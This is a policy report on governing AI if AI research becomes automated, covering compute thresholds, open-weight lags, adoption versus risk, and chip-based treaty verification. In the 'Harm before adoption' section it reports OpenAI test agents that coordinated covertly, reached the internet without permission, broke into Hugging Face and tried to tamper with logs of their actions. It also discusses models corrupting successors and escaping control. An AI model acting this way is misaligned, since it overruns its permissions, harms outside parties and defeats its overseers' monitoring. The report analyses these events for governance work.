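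How training compute is measured would also matter more. Heim and Koessler note that engineers have no standard method for measuring it, and that some chips use integer operations instead of floating-point ones. They consider these details unimportant for a single run, because the largest runs grow so quickly that a small error soon stops mattering. There would be much less room for error if a company deliberately kept its yearly total just under a limit.

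Regulators would still need to measure algorithmic efficiency regularly to know what the compute can produce. A public laboratory could train a model to the same score every few months and record how much compute it took. But the laboratory could use only published methods, and during a rapid acceleration the best methods would probably be ones that companies had not published.

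## Whether frontier development would concentrate or spread

Rules for whole companies work only if regulators know which companies to watch. At the moment that is easy. According to Epoch AI, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in late May 2026, and every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States.

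Automated research could let one company pull so far ahead that the others no longer counted as frontier developers, or it could let so many companies reach dangerous capabilities that no short list would cover them.

### Why the leader could pull away

A company can partly make up for having few chips by hiring good researchers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet Zhipu (Z.ai) makes some of the strongest open-weight models. If AI systems did all the research, hiring would matter much less. A company would have as many researchers as its chips could run, so ten times the chips would mean ten times the researchers as well as ten times the experiments.

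The equation that Chan and colleagues use for software progress gives a rough idea of how much having fewer chips would slow a company down. Suppose two fully automated companies have equally good software, but one has a tenth of the other's chips. If λ, which describes how well additional researchers work in parallel, is 0.71, the smaller company improves its software at about a fifth of the larger one's pace (10^−0.71 ≈ 0.19). The equation leaves out the shortage of chips for experiments, which would slow the smaller company further, and copying, which would help it catch up.

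The leading developer would also have the best automated researchers to itself for a while. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that developers already use new models internally months before releasing them. Today this gives a company's engineers a somewhat better tool than their competitors have. If the model did the research, the company could spend those months building its successor while competitors worked with older models that had already been released.

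If r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. A rival with the same number of chips might automate its research four months after the leader and learn nothing from the leader. It would then go through the same stages four months later, but the gap in capability between them would grow as the leader sped up. If r is below 1, the leader slows down and the gap shrinks. Forethought worries that a leader could turn even a temporary advantage into a lasting one by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them.

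Secrecy would make it harder for other developers to catch up. Human researchers publish papers and change employers, taking what they know with them, while a company can keep automated researchers on its own computers. Developers would also have safety reasons to hold back models that are good at hacking or designing weapons. Forethought expects that even employees could lose access once the company no longer needed them for research, and perhaps only a few executives or officials would know how good the best model was. When Forethought published its study in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still found that mandatory reporting rules either did not adequately cover internal research use or did not specify what companies had to report.

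Rising costs and government intervention could reduce the number of leading AI developers even without automated research. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Serving one more customer costs little by comparison, so AI has features of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one large supplier can undercut everyone else. Governments might also merge companies' work into a single national project, to pool chips or to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. A US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

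Costs have not yet reduced the number of leading companies. In April 2025 Forethought counted only three companies that had ever topped GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A year later a Meta model was within about four points of the best model on Epoch's index. But none of these companies had fully automated its research, so their closeness is weak evidence of what would happen once one did.

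How many countries shared in the gains would depend on which loop drove the acceleration. The leader could run the software loop without anyone else's cooperation, but for more or better chips it would need Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines for printing circuits, power plants and building permits. Those suppliers and governments could demand a share of the benefits, or sell to rivals as well. A software-driven explosion would therefore probably shut out the most countries.

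### How followers catch up

A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's research. Training gets cheaper as methods improve across the industry, and a follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). It can read published papers and hire people who worked on the leading model. Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, gets the finished model at once.

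*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce old capabilities falls. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, it finds the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed.

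The median result is a 16-fold fall per year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives about 60-fold. Earlier research on pretraining alone found a fall of about threefold per year between 2012 and 2023. From these results, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

These figures measure catch-up efficiency, which is how much less compute it takes to reproduce a result that someone has already achieved. Frontier efficiency is how much the best models improve, on a given amount of compute, because of better methods. Catching up can be faster because a strong model can generate training data for smaller ones, and because other companies know that the result is possible. So a 20-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce a result doesn't mean that the best models are improving at that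 rate.

The method is fragile, and its results for individual scores range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. After *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a critic suggested that two models had distorted the result, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the weighted average, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other problems remain. Developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference. Many proprietary models are also missing because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they took.

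Even so, the critic forecast that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the next year, so the two mainly disagreed about how far above threefold the true figure is. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly reports that almost all the evidence points to compute requirements falling several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but that changing some statistical assumptions could shift the estimates by close to a factor of ten.

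Two comparisons from Epoch's table of models imply very different rates of decline in the training compute needed to reach a given score. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher than GPT-4 had 21 months earlier, with about a sixth of the compute, which implies a fall of about threefold a year. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. That implies a fall of more than a hundredfold a year, though Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 "speculative".

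Most of these routes depend on followers being able to see the leader's work. A follower can distil only from a model it can query, and published methods become less useful as they go out of date. One commenter on the MIRI analysis suggested that cheap copies would be less worrying for governance if nobody could make them without the expensive original. Followers have stayed close during years when the leading companies sold access to their strongest models, usually within months of building them. A company that kept its best model for its own research would cut off much of what followers have relied on.

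### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight model trailed the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It did this by finding the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. This test was lenient, since an open-weight model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the benchmark scores. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

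The difference in scores also suggests a lag of more than four months. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, about as far as GPT-5 is behind GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. Epoch adds that its estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot tune for. Leading companies also do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the companies that host open-weight models for private testing sometimes run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

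The lag matters most for security in cyber attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

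In October 2026, a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
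| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models against American ones | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Open-weight models, cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber was narrowing, but Epoch's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, and the gap widened slightly on Epoch's general measure. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

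A single impressive release can also give a misleading picture of how close followers are to the leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals the leading American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Amodei's estimate was about cyber capabilities, and when the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it was the best open-weight model yet but still far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain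 why Kimi K3 comes closer to the leaders on the key benchmarks than on cyber tasks. This may be because a follower cannot learn from answers that the leading companies' safeguards block.

The models that trail the frontier are now useful as well as close behind it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for valuable work in early 2025. Low prices also help these models spread. AISI estimates that an attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

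### What a steady lag can hide

How far a follower trails the leader depends on the leader's pace as well as the lag in months. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a follower four months behind would have missed progress that now takes 40 months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 40 months before July 2026, so the follower would be about as far behind as a company whose best model in July 2026 was still only as good as GPT-4.

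| Pace of progress | Progress missed in a four-month lag, at today's pace | Lag that would keep the gap at today's size |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 4 months | 4 months |
| Twice as fast | 8 months | 2 months |
| Three times as fast | 12 months | 40 days |
| Ten times as fast | 40 months | 12 days |

A regulator who watched only the lag would see no change, even though the capability gap had grown tenfold. The true gap would probably be wider, because the published figures compare publicly available models. If the leader had already been using a better model internally for three months, the follower would be seven months behind, which is almost six years of progress at today's pace.

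A follower would have to match each advance within about 12 days to keep the capability gap at its present size. It would need to learn of the leader's new methods, or get access to the new model, almost immediately. Its own automated researchers would have to be nearly as good as the leader's. It would also have to train a new model within days, although Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can currently take three months or more.

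Catch-up efficiency would help followers, but perhaps not enough. At MIRI's expected rate of 20-fold a year, the compute needed to match a given model falls about 2.7-fold in four months, or in 12 days if efficiency also improved ten times as fast. After that time, a follower would still need more than a third of the compute the leader had used. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips could manage that only by putting a much larger share of them into a single training run or by finding larger efficiency gains than average.

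Open-weight models could shorten the lag if they became good enough to do research. Today a follower that downloads a strong model avoids the cost of training one. If the model could also improve its successor, every company with enough chips could start its own loop a few months after the leader. The follower would speed up too, but from an older model and usually with fewer chips. The lag could shrink quickly if r were below 1, since the leader would slow down as it ran out of easy improvements while the follower was still finding them.

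Published lags also don't measure how long a follower would take to overtake a leader that stopped. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Most published figures are backward-looking because forward-looking ones require a forecast. A follower that mostly copies may advance quickly and then slow down when there is nothing left to copy. If its own research ran at a fifth of the leader's earlier pace, it would need 20 months to make the progress the leader made in four.

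### Few leaders and many followers

Frontier development can stay concentrated while a particular dangerous ability spreads. The same few companies can stay ahead as the frontier advances, but the level of capability needed for that ability stays fixed, so more and more people can become able to build or run a model that has it.

Frontier development was both concentrated and spreading in 2026. Four American companies led Epoch's index in May, but by April Moonshot and Z.ai had each published open-weight models that scored about as high as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best performance of a year or less before. Each dangerous ability that a leading company develops may therefore be available on a home computer about a year later, unless developers hold back the weights or the ability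 needs a much larger model.

Faster research would push the two groups further apart. Suppose a leader progresses at ten times today's pace and builds the first model that can carry out some serious cyber attack unaided. If anyone could download a model with the same ability four months later, the leader would by then be 40 months ahead at today's pace. After a year, when a model with that ability might run on a home computer, the leader would be ten years ahead. Far more people would have the ability by then, but there might be no one left who could match the leader.

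### Who would have to join a treaty

If development concentrated, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments could probably cover every company near the frontier, but the two might find it hard to agree. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might threaten or take preemptive action. A government whose companies were years ahead would have little reason to accept limits, while the government behind would have a strong reason to demand them quickly. Each might also doubt the other's account of its progress, because the best models would be used internally and in secret. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information about incidents and agreeing on which early-warning signs to report.

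If capabilities spread, the most important parties to an agreement would be the states whose companies publish strong open-weight models, even if those companies never led. China is the clearest case, because Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all publish their weights. An agreement without China could limit what American companies built, but anyone could still download a Chinese model with roughly the abilities that the leading American models had several months earlier. Published weights stay in circulation, so a state that joined after a dangerous release could not undo it.

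Other states would matter more as catching up took fewer chips. If a capability that now takes thousands of chips to train soon took a few hundred, dozens of countries would have enough. A treaty that aimed to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of danger would then need either nearly all of them as parties or control over the chips. It would need far fewer parties if it aimed only to slow the frontier.

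If followers progress mainly by copying, a treaty among a few states that slowed the leading companies would also slow countries that never signed, because they would have less to copy. This effect would last until the followers caught up with the last published advance. After that, their progress would depend on how well they could do research on their own. An outsider with capable automated researchers and plenty of chips could overtake companies that had agreed to wait, and at ten times today's pace it could make up a 40-month lead in four months. A slowdown among a few states would therefore be safest before automated research was widely available, but that is also when governments would have the least evidence that a slowdown was needed.

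### What would happen to rules that name companies

Chan and colleagues think the strictest reporting and auditing duties make most sense for companies whose AI systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed some meaningful threshold of it. If capabilities spread, choosing between these two criteria would raise the same dilemma as a compute threshold. The frontier criterion might come to cover only one company, while a fixed threshold would cover a growing number of companies behind the frontier, including some that had only downloaded a model.

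A list of names would also go out of date when the leaders changed. Once research depended mainly on chips, a cloud provider with huge data centres and a mediocre research team could become a frontier developer by using someone else's model to do its research. And if the US government merged the leading laboratories into a national project, a law that named OpenAI and Anthropic would cover companies that no longer did the work it was meant to control.

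Naming companies also carries a political risk. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse poorly written rules to slow down every company except a favourite. When several companies are similarly advanced, the others can complain if a rule is gentler on one of them. If one company were far ahead, it would be harder to tell whether an exemption reflected the company's safety work or its connections.

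Enforcing a duty on a company also depends on people inside it. At present, a developer hiding a dangerous model needs hundreds of employees who could object or report it. If a few executives directed an automated workforce, the regulator's list might stay correct, but hardly anyone could tell the regulator what the company was hiding. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to share what their models can do and how they use their chips, and to give several independent groups access to their strongest systems.

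## Whether real-world risk would change as fast

The third governance target is AI's risk profile, meaning its possible harms and the people who could cause them. A new model can do damage only after somebody uses it, steals it or loses control of it, and faster research may not speed up those steps.

### The case that adoption sets the pace

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for slow change. The paper was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI important, but they call it "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people and institutions adapted.

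Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns the methods into products, and adoption spreads the products through firms, governments and daily life. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank use programming as an example. Language models came first, then code editors built on them, and then people began using the editors to make simple apps.

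Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 systems used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most use decades-old statistical techniques, and none uses a transformer. One reason is that complicated models can fail in ways that tests miss. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

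People also change their habits slowly when little is at stake. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and reorganised the work.

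New products can take a long time too. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to beat every human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but the process took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing and economic policy. They say this would hold even if research on AI methods could speed up without limit. If they are right, the counter-argument is wrong about the risk profile even if all its premises about research speed are true.

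Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to change the world around it. An AI system that could run a company better than its managers has no power over the company until the managers give it access to the accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, so they want safeguards that limit the power AI systems gain. Organisations can monitor a system, give it only the access it needs and install automatic cut-offs. If a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them as quickly as possible, people would stop using it long before they trusted it with anything important.

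Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar approach to misuse. They argue that a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than training the model to refuse. They therefore oppose most rules that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand shocks, for example by hardening infrastructure and requiring companies to report incidents.

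The analysis leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. This is a large gap for anyone applying the analysis to international rules, because fear of a rival's military use is one of the main reasons governments might want a treaty.

### Self-improving AI and strong AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor said little about self-improving AI in the original essay, and explained why in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025. They do not think self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because they believe the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI are outside the AI systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. They mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes faster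 improvement in models from faster effects on society.

The guide also says in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. So the guide doesn't treat research speed as completely irrelevant.

Two months later they published a joint statement with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until then, they expect that automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up, but not dramatically.

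They also agree that AI would stop being normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, but they disagree about whether that will happen. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

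The joint statement does not settle when AI stops being normal. The *AI 2027* team thinks it could happen somewhat before strong AGI, especially if AI matches the best people at most jobs long before it matches them at all jobs. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong to the original essay, makes the related objection that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first without making it a continuation of earlier technologies. Electrification's slow spread over forty years is a poor guide to a technology that might later also reorganise the factories itself.

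The joint statement also says that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. It calls on companies to tell the public about new capabilities, safety incidents and the methods they use to control their systems. This is a notable concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the statement's five authors, because they had argued that risk comes mainly from the use of AI rather than its development, and a secret acceleration would happen entirely within development.

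### How fast firms have taken up AI

Recent adoption figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, according to Census Bureau survey results discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. AI companies adopt their own models far more quickly. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has jumped.

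Firms that do use AI may not produce much more with it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Developers who write code faster still have to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it.

The Census figures may understate the change, because they count a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. A commenter on the newsletter Second Thoughts argues that AI companies' rapid revenue growth shows that many businesses are integrating AI quickly, and that stories about individual firms' difficulties deserve little weight by comparison. Revenue is good evidence that customers are using more AI, but weaker evidence that they have trusted it with dangerous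 decisions, since a company can spend a lot on AI that drafts emails and writes code.

For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating a feature's release as adoption. Nearly a year after OpenAI released reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures show that access and use can differ greatly, but they predate much better models, so they don't show how large the difference is now.

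Researchers expect a long delay between capability and use. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. In a survey one year earlier, the date for full automation was 2164. A forecast that moves by 48 years in one year is of little use for planning, though it is plausible that full automation would come later than machines capable of it.

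### Harm before adoption

Some recent evidence points the other way, because models became more dangerous, and did damage, without waiting for adoption.

OpenAI rates its models under a safety policy called the Preparedness Framework. Roughly, a "High" rating means that a model could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" rating means that it could open up new ones. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI launched with a High rating for cyber attacks, according to its system card. In September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating. The change took seven months, about as long as the share of American firms using AI took to rise by four percentage points.

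OpenAI assigns these ratings itself, and it applied the High rating as a precaution. The ratings measure what a model could do, not the harm people have done with it. OpenAI has restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so the public's exposure has grown less than the model's ability. That protection depends on OpenAI keeping control of the model and on other developers taking similar care when their models become as capable.

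A developer can also lose control of a model while testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents hacking tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Chan and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute on other incidents during cyber tests. In September, Willison (2026) reported that an investigator had found another message board, on which OpenAI agents communicated through public wikis.

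The Hugging Face incident involved no customer, no malicious user and no slow process of adoption. It is also hard to reconcile with the expectation that a system will prove itself in minor jobs before it gains power. The agents took power over Hugging Face's computers that nobody had given them, while OpenAI was running the kind of test that is supposed to reveal dangerous behaviour before release.

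Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably reply that the damage was far short of a catastrophe, and that although OpenAI's barriers failed, engineers know how to build better ones, for example by running tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet. They have always accepted that AI systems sometimes deceive people, and they treat deception as an engineering problem. But engineers need time to learn from one failure before the next, stronger model arrives. If research ran ten times as fast, a precaution that took six months to design and install would be ready only after AI had advanced as much as it now does in five years.

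Chan and colleagues add that automation could make people less able to catch such failures, because researchers who do less of the work themselves have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A model with harmful goals could also corrupt the training of its successor, and more capable systems that escaped might keep running on computers outside their developer's control. Anthropic likewise says that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, and that securing and monitoring AI systems would then matter much more. All of these problems can develop inside one company before its products are widely adopted.

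### Which risks wait for adoption

The more people who have to use AI before anyone gets hurt, the longer slow adoption delays the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. That could happen only after hundreds of millions of people had installed it, so smaller failures would have years to provoke a response. Mass unemployment also requires many employers to reorganise their work.

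A cyber attack needs only one capable group. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers who built their system around Claude Code in 2025 did not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt anything. Most causes of slow adoption don't apply to attackers. A hospital tests a new tool for months because a mistake could kill a patient, whereas a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. At the prices that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated for its simulated attacks, an attacker could afford hundreds of failures. Attackers also don't need regulators' approval or customers for their code.

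Still, attackers have to learn what the models do well, connect them to other tools and avoid getting caught. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and hostile states use AI, which makes it hard to tell how quickly these groups take up new methods.

Putting Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments together with the incidents of 2026 gives a rough ordering:

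| Risk | Who has to use AI before the harm occurs | What delays it | Likely effect of faster research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass job losses | Many employers | Reorganising firms and workflows | Small at first |
| Accidents in medicine or finance | Institutions that trust AI with important decisions | Testing, regulation and legal liability | Small at first |
| Cyber attacks | One skilled group | Access to a strong enough model | Large, unless defenders speed up too |
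| Biological attacks | One group | Laboratory skill and materials | Uncertain |
| Loss of control during research | The developer alone | The developer's own precautions | Large |

Slow adoption has benefits, but it also delays protection. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Many of those defenders run hospitals, power grids and government offices, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly. If they are right, their remedy could arrive too late.

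They could answer that the software companies that supply hospitals and power grids can adopt AI much faster than hospitals and grid operators can. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software for security flaws. That helps everyone who installs the corrected software, including organisations that never use AI.

### Cyber attacks and pandemics

If cyber attack and defence both speed up, as Chan and colleagues think they could, defenders have some natural advantages, since they can inspect their own code and fix a flaw before anyone else knows about it.

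But in a footnote, Chan and colleagues add that human organisational processes could still slow defenders down. Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in hospital software and writes a fix within an hour, but the hospital updates its computers once a month. An attacker can use AI to work out the flaw from the fix, and may have up to a month to exploit it. Better AI could produce the fix sooner without changing the hospital's update schedule. So the balance between attackers and defenders could differ widely between targets, with large technology companies keeping pace while small hospitals and town councils fall behind.

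Automatic updates would help, but a faulty one would reach every hospital at once. A hospital that waits a month to update is partly protecting itself against that.

Defence against a pandemic has longer delays, because people have to make and distribute vaccines while the virus spreads by itself. If AI cut vaccine design from two months to two days, but making and distributing the vaccine still took ten months, the whole process would shrink from a year to just over ten months.

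A randomised trial published in February 2026 suggests that the attacker's side of biology also has slow steps. Researchers gave people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who could use only the internet. So AI models that score well on written biology tests did not make beginners competent in the laboratory.

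The trial is only partly reassuring. So few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. It tested models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026. Trained biologists are also a concern, since they already have the practical skills the beginners lacked and might gain more from advice on design.

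Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because much of the relevant information is already online. They would focus on controlling dangerous materials and equipment and screening orders. Those measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI, and remain useful however fast research moves. But the argument is weaker if AI can give an attacker knowledge or judgement that is not online, or help them get around the screening.

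Chan and colleagues warn that the order in which advances arrive could worsen the mismatch. A model might become able to help with biological weapons before its developer has found reliable safeguards against misuse. Faster research would mean that other companies' models, including open-weight ones, gained that ability sooner after its discovery. Governments could fund medical countermeasures and expand vaccine factories beforehand, but both take years, so governments would have to start while the danger was still uncertain.

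### Rules aimed at particular harms

Faster research would affect some parts of the risk profile more than others, and the list of serious harms would probably change slowly. Chan and colleagues mainly worry that an intelligence explosion would bring forward dangers people already discuss, including cyber attacks, biological attacks, job losses and loss of control. A rule like California's vetoed SB 1047, which targeted mass casualties and very large financial damage, would still describe outcomes worth preventing even if ten years of progress happened in one.

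The range of actors who could cause those harms might change much faster. In early 2026, a rule against AI-enabled hacking could reasonably have focused on criminals and hostile governments. After July, it also had to cover a developer's own agents during a test. If strong models spread within months of first appearing, the rule would soon have to cover many more attackers, even though the harm had stayed the same.

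Governments therefore need different kinds of evidence for different risks. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI systems can do and whether this changes the balance between attackers and defenders. Changes to workforce policy can wait for observed effects, such as layoffs or rising productivity. Adoption figures would be a poor guide to security risks, since they rose by only four percentage points in the months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

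## Whether chip-based verification could be outpaced

Rival governments would want proof that the others were keeping an AI agreement, whichever target its rules used. A country that held back its own companies while a rival secretly carried on could lose its lead for nothing. Most proposals for checking compliance start with chips, because advanced AI needs many of them and inspectors can count them. Chip-based verification uses features in AI chips, or devices attached to the chips and data centres, to check compliance.

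These checks take years to develop and install. If AI systems automated research, the checks could stop working before anyone replaced them.

### What a government would need to know

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job into four questions:

- Did each company use its chips for the work it reported?
- Did that work obey the rules, for instance by producing a model that passed the required safety tests?
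- Did the known data centres also do work that nobody reported?
- Are there data centres that nobody reported at all?

A cheat needs only one gap, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale work, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Checking smaller work would intrude on a much larger share of ordinary computing.

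Proponents of chip-based verification prefer counting chips to tracking electricity, algorithms or data, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms and data take up almost no space. Also, only a small number of companies have the computing power that frontier development needs, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

Secrecy makes verification harder, because no government wants to show a rival its best models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way around this. While a model trains, the hardware turns the data and code into a short string of characters, which the company hands over. The string reveals nothing about the data, but nobody can later pass off different data as the original. The company then loads the real data into a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard. Computers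 there check that the data match the string, run the agreed tests and release only the results. *AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets.

### How the checks would work

Inspectors can check where chips are by visiting data centres and counting the chips there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this as possible immediately if governments grant access. Chips could instead report their own locations remotely, but this works only if nobody can falsify the reports. Baker and colleagues would also follow random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, so that large numbers could not be diverted to a secret data centre. Satellite images could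 help find big sites but might miss one that was underwater or disguised.

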